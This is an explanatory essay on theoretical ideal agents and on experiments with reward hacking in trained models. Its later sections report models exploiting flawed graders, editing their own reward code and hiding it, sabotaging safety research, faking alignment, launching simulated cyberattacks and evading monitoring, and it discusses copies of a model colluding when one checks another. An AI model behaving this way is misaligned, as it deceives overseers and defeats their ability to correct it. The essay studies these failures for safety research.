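The Golden Handcuffs agent loses its caution less easily than the robot with the off switch, which loses its uncertainty through ordinary observation. Ordinary observation cannot refute the hypothesis that disaster will follow the van's first trip onto a motorway, and Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's probability for such a disaster cannot fall below a certain level before that trip occurs. The caution does fade for events that mentors repeatedly bring about without harm.

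Defending Golden Handcuffs on the grounds that no agent will ever know everything relies on a limit to the agent's knowledge, which the omnipotence test forbids. This defence is better justified than most of its kind, because the limit has been proved for this agent. But the proof depends on the Solomonoff prior. A trained network has no such prior written into it, and it may be confident about things it has never experienced, such as motorways.

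## Which problems come from the idealisation itself

BoMAI, Golden Handcuffs and AIXI are all agents that nobody can build exactly. Some of AIXI's faults exist only because it has unlimited computation or is not part of its world, and designers of real systems can ignore those faults. We can find them by asking whether each known problem would remain if the agent's computation were finite.

### No computer can run AIXI

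Leike and Hutter prove that no program behaves exactly as AIXI does, whichever universal machine defines it. If someone had such a program, they could put a copy of it inside an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent acts as the copy does, and gives the full reward forever once the agent does anything else. A computer could run this environment, so AIXI would give it some weight, say one in a thousand. After enough steps without reward, AIXI would expect continuing to act as the copy does to bring less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. Deviating would be worth at least a thousandth, so AIXI would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program behaves as AIXI does.

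The trick in this proof also works against real programs, so no agent, ideal or real, does well in every environment. An environment that can run a copy of a program can always withhold reward from it. For example, if a chess program always answers the same moves in the same way, someone who owns a copy can play it at home until they find a game that it loses, then repeat that game at a tournament.

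People might still hope to approximate AIXI. A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce successive estimates that converge on it, even if nobody knows when they will get close. *On the Computability of AIXI* treats limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal to guide practical work. The Solomonoff prior meets this requirement, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes. A computer can run every program for progressively longer and add a program's weight to the total once its output matches the data. The total never falls, but nobody can say how much is missing, because a program that has printed nothing so far may or may not print something later.

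AIXI in its original form is not limit computable, at least for some universal machines. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good. Values that agree to a million decimal places may still differ at the next, so calculating more digits can never confirm a tie. The other reason is that the original definition, for an agent with an infinite lifetime, counts rewards only in histories that never end. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues forever without further reward. This AIXI presses the second button, because the definition doesn't count the reward of 1 in a history that ends.

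Leike and Hutter remove both obstacles by counting every reward the agent receives, whether or not the history ends later, and by accepting an agent whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best. This nearly optimal agent is limit computable, and the margin can shrink towards zero over time. Designers don't need to know whether two actions are exactly equal in value, so both obstacles are artefacts of the definition.

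The nearly optimal agent is still far too slow to use. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, it would be ten billion times greater. But each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs, so an exhaustive search could then cover programs only 33 bits, or about four typed characters, longer than it can today.

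### An agent that never leaves the ring road

A program's length, and so its weight in the Solomonoff prior, depends on the universal machine that runs it, much as a sentence's length depends on the language. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* calls it confusing that a formal version of Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are more likely, requires choosing a machine.

For pure prediction, the choice of machine matters little in the long run. If a 200-bit program lets the first machine imitate the second, no hypothesis is more than 200 bits longer on the first than on the second. A bad choice therefore causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. However, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that this answer conflicts with the usual answer to incomputability, which is to use computable approximations. Predictors based on different machines come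 to agree as data accumulate, but their computable approximations may not.

For agents that act, the choice of prior can matter forever. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI stick to almost any behaviour its designers pick. Suppose they pick driving a delivery van by the ring road every day, which earns 0.3 of the maximum reward. The prior then puts nearly all its weight on an added hypothesis that everything is normal until the van takes another road, after which every reward is zero.

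Let $\xi$ be AIXI's ordinary weighted mixture of hypotheses, $\nu$ the extra hypothesis, and $\varepsilon$ a small number. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure of $\nu$. On the ring road, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict exactly the same things, so driving it never changes these odds. Another road is worth nothing if $\nu$ is true and at most 1 if $\nu$ is false, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.0099. The ring road is worth 0.3, so the agent will stay on it unless its expected value falls to about 0.01.

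Whether AIXI is the best possible agent therefore depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Agents are compared by their Legg-Hutter score, a measure of intelligence that takes a weighted average of reward over all computable environments. AIXI gets the highest score if the score and the agent use the same machine. If they use different machines, AIXI can score almost as badly as any agent could. On some machines, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as AIXI.

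We could try to exclude dogmatic machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of "natural". Requiring that a short program on the dogmatic machine can imitate an ordinary machine does not help, because with $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 a 7-bit program is enough. Also requiring that a short program on the ordinary machine can imitate the dogmatic one rules out complicated dogmas, but someone still has to choose the ordinary machine. Markus Müller looked for a preferred set of weights over machines, based on how easily each imitates the others, and showed that none exists.

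Finite computation does not remove the problem. According to Leike and Hutter, any agent that weighs hypotheses in this way can suffer from it if its designers can set the weights freely. The exceptions are agents that care only about the next reward, because threats about the future cannot deter them, and agents in some worlds where every mistake can be undone. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes of hypotheses that do not contain the agent's own mixture. The freedom to pick a strange universal machine is an artefact of the idealisation, since nobody will build an agent on one. But an agent that starts with a strong bias and explores too little will keep that bias on any computer.

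One remedy is to force the agent to explore. A design called BayesExp does this and eventually does well, on average over time, whichever machine it uses. But it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Golden Handcuffs instead uses the same expectation that keeps the van on the ring road, that unfamiliar actions will end badly. Whether a dogmatic prior is a fault or a safety measure depends on whether the familiar behaviour is good.

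### Hypotheses with a purpose of their own

Paul Christiano has argued that the Solomonoff prior is "malign", meaning that some of its most probable hypotheses would be the work of intelligent beings who want to influence whoever uses it. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets the argument out at length. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A short program can simulate a whole universe, because simple laws can produce complicated results. The prior therefore gives some weight to many universes besides ours.
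2. Intelligent life evolves in some of them. The prior sets no limit on running time, so a civilisation there can have as long as it needs.
3. Such a civilisation could work out that people elsewhere might make important decisions with the Solomonoff prior, and that its own universe is one of the hypotheses they would be weighing.
4. A hypothesis also has to specify which part of the simulated universe to read as its output. The civilisation could take control of the places that are easiest to specify and write there the data that some predictor has seen so far.
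5. This output would fit the predictor's data as well as the truth does. At a decisive moment, the civilisation could write something false that serves its own ends.

The false hypothesis outweighs the correct one if it is shorter. Suppose the laws of our universe take 400 bits to describe, and specifying the camera whose pictures someone wants to predict takes another 100, so the correct hypothesis is 500 bits long. Suppose the laws of the other universe also take 400 bits, and an easily specified place there takes 40. The civilisation has to divide its efforts among about a trillion important decisions, which adds another 40. Its hypothesis is then 480 bits long, and being 20 bits shorter gives it about a million times the weight. These numbers are invented, and with others the correct hypothesis would have more weight.

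The 20 bits come from something the civilisation knows and the prior leaves out. Anyone who uses the prior to predict a camera's pictures has a computer connected to that camera, and relatively few places in a universe are connected to such a computer. Cole Wyeth made a related point in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025). The Solomonoff prior does not account for being run on a computer, although any real predictor is part of the universe it predicts. Wyeth had been sceptical of the argument but came to think that an attacker might be able to exploit this omission, though he still has many reservations.

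One reply is that different civilisations would want different things. If some write false data and others write true data to keep the predictor honest, the overall effect is unclear. This offers little reassurance, because the predictor would still depend on which civilisations won out. Another difficulty is that a civilisation trying to foresee what a user of the prior will do has to predict a calculation that includes the civilisation itself. It could only approximate that calculation, its approximation would contain a still rougher one, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small.

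The reply most relevant to real systems is that nobody will ever run the Solomonoff prior. A commenter on Wyeth's post observed that any robot would use an approximation, to which the argument may or may not apply. For example, a predictor that stops each program after a trillion steps would stop long before any civilisation had evolved inside one. In its literal form, the argument therefore needs unlimited computation. In the title of a 2022 post listed in LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments*, Charlie Steiner grants that the prior is malign but says this is not a big deal.

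A limited predictor could still reach the same conclusion by reasoning about other civilisations without simulating them. People who have never simulated a universe already discuss whether they are living in a simulation. If an AI thought it was probably in a simulation whose makers would decide what it saw next, its predictions would depend on what it thought they wanted. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the original argument depends little on the prior and that a more general one can replace it. If he is right, finite computation is not a complete defence.

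Christiano's *Better priors as a safety problem* raises a related concern about trained models. It argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks need more data and generalise in ways that people would not endorse. Christiano thinks this is a problem for alignment. It can arise if the explanations that are easiest for a network to learn differ from the ones people would accept, even without a civilisation in another universe.

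### The anvil problem

The prior does not account for being run on a computer, which is one effect of the Cartesian boundary. The best-known effect is the anvil problem, in which AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head because it cannot fully represent its own destruction.

AIXI can learn part of what an anvil does. One of its hypotheses could simulate a robot's body and predict that the camera goes dark when an anvil lands on it. Some hypotheses stop producing output, which Leike and Hutter mention could be interpreted as the agent's death. But if the anvil would hit only the processor that chooses the robot's actions, and leave the camera and reward cable intact, AIXI would plan its next moves as if the processor still worked. Its formula assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, and no hypothesis can correct this assumption because hypotheses cover only how the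 world responds to actions.

The amount of computing power makes no difference to this problem. An approximation of AIXI that could run on a laptop would have the same blind spot if it had the same boundary. Its designers could teach it to avoid anvils by punishing it whenever it went near one, but it still would not understand how damage to its processor would affect its later choices.

A trained model need not have this blind spot. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, describes current agents built on large models as predictors of both observations and actions. Such a model could learn that damaged computers make bad decisions and apply this to itself. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model does this.

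### A world larger than the agent

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, discusses agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot contain an exact model of everything in that world. For example, a computer with one terabyte of memory, in a room with nine others like it, cannot store a full copy of what all ten contain.

AIXI's hypotheses are all computable but AIXI itself is not, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. If two AIXI agents played a game against each other, neither could consider a correct hypothesis about the other. Most guarantees about learning require an agent's beliefs to have a "grain of truth", which means that they give the actual world some weight.

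AIXI's difficulty in reasoning about other AIXIs is an artefact of the idealisation, and a mathematical device can remove it. A real agent's difficulty in modelling a world larger than itself gets worse with less computation, because the agent has to leave more out of its model. Infra-Bayesianism is one attempt to deal with this second problem.

#### Treating actions as data

The most direct repair is to drop the separation between actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which treats its actions and observations as one sequence and predicts it with Solomonoff's method. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but according to Wyeth and Hutter, nobody had analysed it in detail.

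Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in about the simplest environment there is, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. Ordinary AIXI learns this quickly, but they prove that for some sequence of choices, joint AIXI never settles on the right prediction.

The failure is connected with the fact that Solomonoff's probabilities for what comes next add up to less than 1, because some programs produce no further output. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1 at every step, it learns this environment and every other one that involves no chance. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with chance events, but the question is open.

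No computer program could produce the harmful sequence of choices, so an agent that follows a fixed program without using chance could never make those choices in this environment. Even joint AIXI, which no computer can run, might never make them, and nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments.

#### An oracle that may toss a coin

Researchers at MIRI found another repair, the reflective oracle. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, such as whether a program will output 1 with probability above 50%.

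A reflective oracle avoids paradox by answering at random when the true probability is exactly the one in the question. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

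An AIXI with such an oracle can consider hypotheses in which the world contains agents like itself. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so this version has an approximation that improves the longer it runs. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They think its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. For example, an agent that has all the computation it could use has no reason to want a faster processor.

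#### Predicting oneself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on these oracles. Each of its agents holds beliefs about whole universes that include it. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so what it learns about itself can change what it believes about others. The paper proves that these agents have a grain of truth, and can therefore predict one another consistently even though each is predicting the others' predictions.

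Suppose two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will choose as it does expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from betraying, so it cooperates. An agent that sees no connection between the two choices betrays. Philosophers disagree about which agent is right, since one player's choice does not cause the other's.

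An agent using the Solomonoff prior tends to expect connections between its behaviour and the rest of its universe. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two unrelated agents needs about 2,000 bits for them. A universe with two copies of the same agent needs little more than 1,000, because the description can reuse them, so the prior gives that universe far more weight. The paper proves that the prior always implies some connection of this kind.

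For safety, this is one of the more useful results about ideal agents, because developers run many copies of one model. If they use one copy to check another, they should consider that the two may cooperate without exchanging a message. The theorem concerns agents with unlimited computation, but the reasoning requires only that an agent recognises its similarity to the other.

### From the ideal to the machine

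Genewein and colleagues think this work addresses two shortcomings of AIXI: it cannot see itself as part of its environment, and it cannot consider other agents like itself. But they say that a significant gap remains between AIXI theory and current practice, and that the theory has not been the main force behind modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately tell an engineer how to build a modern combustion engine. They think people may build superhuman AI before anyone closes the gap.

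The comparison also suggests that the theory could be used to set limits. Thermodynamics sets a maximum efficiency for engines, and AIXI similarly sets an upper limit on any agent's Legg-Hutter score, although Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that this score, which is an average, may be the wrong measure.

They also take the choice of universal machine more seriously than theorists often do, and suggest that it may matter in practice. Their possible remedy is to train a predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources, so that the data replace the arbitrary starting bias. Developers of large models already do something like this, but do not know exactly what bias results.

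The table sorts the problems by what happens to them when computation is finite.

| Problem | With finite computation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI has to detect exact ties and ignores rewards in histories that end | Disappears if the agent may be slightly less than optimal and counts every reward | Artefact |
| An environment with a copy of the agent can defeat it | Remains, if the environment has enough computing power to run the copy | Real problem |
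| A strange universal machine makes AIXI follow any dogma | Nobody would build an agent on such a machine | Artefact |
| An agent with a strong initial bias never explores enough to lose it | Remains, and forced exploration can be dangerous | Real problem |
| Civilisations inside hypotheses manipulate predictions | The literal version disappears, but a limited AI might reason its way to a similar result | Undecided |
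| An agent cannot foresee damage to the part of it that chooses | Remains in any agent with a Cartesian boundary; trained models may not have one | Real for Cartesian agents, undecided for trained models |
| AIXI cannot consider a world that contains AIXI | Reflective oracles remove it even for unlimited agents | Artefact |
| The world is too large for the agent to model exactly | Gets worse | Real problem |
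| Joint AIXI fails to learn a trivial environment | An agent that follows a fixed program without chance never produces the harmful actions there | Artefact |
| Similar agents cooperate without communicating | Possible wherever agents recognise the similarity, but the proof covers only ideal agents | Undecided |

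## Experiments on trained models

A trained model has no Solomonoff prior and is not defined as a reward maximiser, so the theorems about AIXI and BoMAI do not establish how it will behave. Experiments can test two predictions drawn from the analysis of these ideal agents. One is that a flaw in a proxy objective that is harmless under weak optimisation becomes harmful under strong optimisation. The other is that capable systems trained by reward will pursue the reward signal itself.

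People use the term "reward hacking" for several kinds of behaviour, and evidence of one kind may not be evidence of another:

- A system exploits a flawed score when it scores well without doing what its designers wanted. A pupil does this by memorising the answers to old exam papers.
- A system tampers with the score when it changes the process that produces or records it. A pupil does this by altering a mark in the teacher's book.
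- A system values reward when a high score is its goal and it uses whatever method gets one. A pupil like this might even study hard, if that was the surest way to a good mark.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming problems that leave room for cheating. A coding agent can exploit the tests by writing the expected answers straight into its program, or tamper with them by editing the test files. To detect cheating, Gabor and colleagues used tests hidden from the agent, a language model that judged the code, and a check for edited test files. The judge was very good at catching clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. None of these methods reveals why an agent cheated, so they can't show whether it values reward.

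### Optimising against a flawed score

Developers often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimise a language model to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of the answers changes as this optimisation gets stronger.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. A tenth of the labels were kept for checking, and the rest were used to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model's answers were then optimised against each proxy and scored by the gold model, whose scores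 played no part in the optimisation.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the training program uses the proxy's scores to adjust the language model's parameters. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of optimisation by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from where they started. These formulas fitted the gold scores:

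$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the original model and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The number $\alpha$ controls how fast the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ controls how fast the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

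For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9, so $d$ is about 2.4. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 (invented values), the gold score rises by 2.43 × (1 − 0.2 × 2.43), or about 1.25, which is almost exactly the peak. With 60,000 answers, $d$ is 3.16 and the gain falls to 1.16. Under this formula, the gain would reach zero at $d$ = 5, which takes about 200 billion answers.

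Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers. They then extended the data to 60,000 answers, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

One test question was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy selected "A sponge" from 10 answers and a description of a tornado from 100. Between the two, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, however. From 30,000 answers, the proxy selected one about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

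#### Why the score falls

Random errors in the proxy would not by themselves make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy can then be expected to score 1 point above average on the gold score. Stronger selection still improves the answers, but the gold score rises only half as fast as the proxy score.

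The gold score falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about unusual answers. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind account for most of $\beta$. They found that $\beta$ shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger.

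They also compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This limits the prediction, because making a model more capable does not have the same effect as optimising it harder, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

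#### Later tests

Later work has mostly confirmed the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

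Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true values of the possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve, and the optimiser learns about them only from comparisons. They prove that the average gain $\Delta$ can't exceed a limit:

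$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of the true values, and $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, 600 comparisons give a logarithm of 7.1, so the upper bound stops rising once $K$ reaches 7.1. With 300,000 comparisons, it stops rising at 13.3. Using 500 times as much data therefore less than doubles the amount of optimisation that can be useful. The theorem shows only that the guaranteed upper bound stops rising, not that further optimisation does harm.

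Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons, then evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. For the same proxy, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish the two fits. The test did favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The experiment used no human judgements, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new language model.

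#### From the curve to the limit

The best-of-$n$ formula must fail for large enough $n$, because it has the gold score falling forever as $n$ grows. If answers have a maximum length, a language model can write only finitely many of them. With enough samples, the selected answer will always be the one with the highest possible proxy score, and the gold score will settle at that answer's value. The formula for reinforcement learning has a problem at the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite, and Gao and colleagues say that it probably does not hold there.

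The experiment therefore supports the curve over the range it covered, which for best-of-$n$ sampling ends at a KL divergence of about 10. The value at the limit depends on the quality of the answer the proxy scores highest, which could be excellent or terrible and will almost never appear in ordinary samples. The omnipotence test depends on the quality of this answer, which can't be determined from the fitted curve.

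Gao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating to more capable models. Their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they say the curves may no longer hold once models can.

### Sudden changes as agents grow

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy and varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. In five of the nine cases, larger agents did worse by the true measure. In four of those five the change was abrupt, so designers would not get the warning that a smooth curve can give.

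In one traffic task, the designers want short journeys but reward a high average speed. Small networks learn to let a car from the slip road merge, which slows the other cars a little. Larger networks learn to stop that car on the slip road. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 20 drive at 20 metres a second, the average is 20. If it stays stopped and the others drive at 22, the average across all 20 is 20.9, although one car never arrives. Tests on the smaller networks alone would have given no reason to expect the larger ones to block the car.

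Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable by training them for longer or giving them finer control. Longer training of an Atari agent first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control of a traffic agent's cars left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In most cases the two rewards were strongly correlated even as agents exploited the difference between them, so a high correlation does not mean that a proxy is safe to optimise.

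The other four proxies caused no such harm. In the Atari game, a proxy that rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible also led larger agents to higher game scores, because they flew better and passed more checkpoints. Some agents did exploit a bug that froze the plane at the start. One of the five harmful cases is debatable. Larger insulin agents reduced the patient's health risk, and Pan and colleagues count this as worse only because their true measure is the cost of treatment. At their prices, avoiding one emergency visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin, but the larger agents' extra insulin cost more than the reduction in risk saved.

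Pan and colleagues tried several detectors on five tasks, each meant to detect an abrupt change by comparing a new agent with a smaller, trusted one. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad agent above an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector in their main comparison scored below 60% on at least one task.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect exploitation. Wang and Huang prove, under their assumptions, that a system with limited effort will tend to neglect qualities that its evaluation doesn't measure. Giving the system more tools makes this worse, because tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so an evaluation budget that grows only in proportion to the number of tools falls behind the number of pairs. The proof doesn't establish how harmful the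 neglect will be. Wang and Huang also conjecture that systems above some level of capability will move from exploiting an evaluation to damaging it.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

A system can exploit a score without wanting a high score. The traffic agent, for example, may have learned only when to brake. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that we should not generally expect training by reward to produce a system that wants reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it chose the reward over the pizza.

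The argument starts from how training works, and goes roughly as follows:

1. The training program uses the reward to decide how much to strengthen the computations that led to an action. The reward is not something the network has to represent or want.
2. Training can strengthen only computations that took place. If a kitchen robot earned its rewards while working out which plates were dirty, training strengthens its attention to dirty plates. Plans to seize the reward counter never came before a reward, so nothing has strengthened them.
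3. The robot may later become clever enough to understand the counter. It will judge a plan to seize the counter by the goals it already has, and if those are about clean plates, the plan does not serve them.

On this view, reward shapes the network during training but is not necessarily something the network pursues. A trained network need not contain anything like AIXI's formula. Training might produce a network that seeks reward, but the definition of reinforcement learning does not imply that it will.

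In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust a network directly according to the rewards it received, without a model of the future. Gao and colleagues used one such method, PPO.

According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, objects that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest examples are programs that plan by predicting rewards and choosing the plan with the highest total. Turner's argument does not apply to these programs, but the argument about AIXI might.

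*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes between a goal as a state that an agent tries to bring about and a goal as a measure of success that shapes what the agent learns. For example, a tennis player tries to land the ball in a corner, while winning or losing points shapes how they play in future. If a system stops learning before its release, only the first kind of goal operates afterwards. People keep learning while they act, so both kinds operate at once. A model that kept learning after its release would be more like a person in this respect.

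Turner's argument also assumes that thoughts about the grader don't come before rewards during training, and developers can break this assumption by accident. If a training task is easier to cheat at than to solve, such thoughts do come before rewards, and training strengthens them. A language model is particularly likely to have these thoughts because it has read about tests and graders and may reason in words before it acts. Researchers could therefore test the argument by training a model on tasks where cheating is rewarded and checking whether it goes on to seek reward elsewhere.

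### When cheating spreads

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, led by Carson Denison. The researchers first trained language models on tasks that rewarded mild forms of cheating, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. They then gave the models access to the code that computed their own reward. Some models edited the code and hid what they had done, although they hadn't been trained to do either. The experiment showed that training on milder exploitation can lead to reward tampering. Because the researchers had built the tasks to invite cheating, the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

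In late 2025, another Anthropic study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, used real tasks from the company's training of coding models. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in documents or in its instructions, and trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. It sabotaged research on AI safety in 12% of trials and pretended to share its developers' aims in 50% of its responses to separate questions.

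The researchers also found that changing the instructions during training could break the link between cheating and misbehaviour elsewhere. When the instructions made cheating acceptable in that setting, the model cheated just as often, but the misbehaviour elsewhere did not follow in the same way. The same behaviour earned the reward in both cases, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned. This supports Turner's claim that reward shapes a network without automatically becoming its goal, though it does not show that the resulting goals are safe.

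Attempts to repeat the effect have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a UK AISI follow-up to the study that did not use Anthropic's private training tasks, reports some of the same kind of misalignment. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to get models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to cheat through reinforcement learning. These models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless they were instructed to look for ways to do it. A model can't learn from the rewards for cheating until it has cheated, so weaker models may seem safe only because they rarely find a way to cheat.

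Researchers have also tried to keep reward hacking from leading to wider misalignment by changing what a model believes about cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), they trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. They trained control models on a version of the same problems with the loopholes closed. The documents did not protect the model from wider misalignment, so other ways of conveying the same idea do not always have the effect of an instruction given during training.

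### A model trained on the worst tasks

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic carried out a larger version of the experiment, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models, which they named Hacker-Opus, on 80 of the company's own training tasks that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model launched unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to avoid safety monitoring.

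Neither of the important controls, the same model before this training and Anthropic's released models, showed a comparable level of dangerous behaviour, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's findings. The comparison with the earlier version is strong evidence that the extra training caused the change. It does not show that ordinary training would have as large an effect, because the researchers picked bad tasks on purpose. But when Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026 to review them, it found problems such as exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings in more than 10% of them. In February it had undone three days of training on another model after seeing signs of reward hacking.

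Qi and colleagues call Hacker-Opus a "reward-on-the-episode seeker" because it would misbehave to get a reward in the current task but behaved well where there was no clear grader. BoMAI is designed to have a similar motive. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a commentary on the experiment, explains that Hacker-Opus refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could make it accept such requests by saying they would grade it and making the grader visible.

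The commentary contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which a model trained to write insecure code gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues found also extended beyond graded tasks. Cheating in training can evidently generalize in more than one way, and no theory yet predicts how it will generalize in a particular model.

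The result confirms a conditional form of the prediction about reward, that a capable model can come to seek reward by almost any available means if its training has repeatedly rewarded it for cheating. The controls count against the stronger claim that every capable model trained by reward will do so. They also fit Turner's account, in which a model learns to pursue reward only if thinking about reward has led to reward.

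Good behaviour in a control is limited evidence that a model is safe. If a model never tampers in 10,000 independent trials, it could still, at 95% confidence, tamper in up to about 3,000 of ten million uses. This bound also assumes that later situations resemble the trials. Someone who tested Hacker-Opus only on tasks without a visible grader could have judged it safe after any number of trials.

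### Testing whether a model values reward

A model that cheats may care about what the grader rewards, or it may only have learned a habit. Researchers can test this by changing the model's beliefs about the grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Suppose a waiter recommends the fish every evening. If he switches to the lamb as soon as he hears that the manager pays a bonus for it, the bonus matters to him, but if he keeps recommending the fish, he may just like fish.

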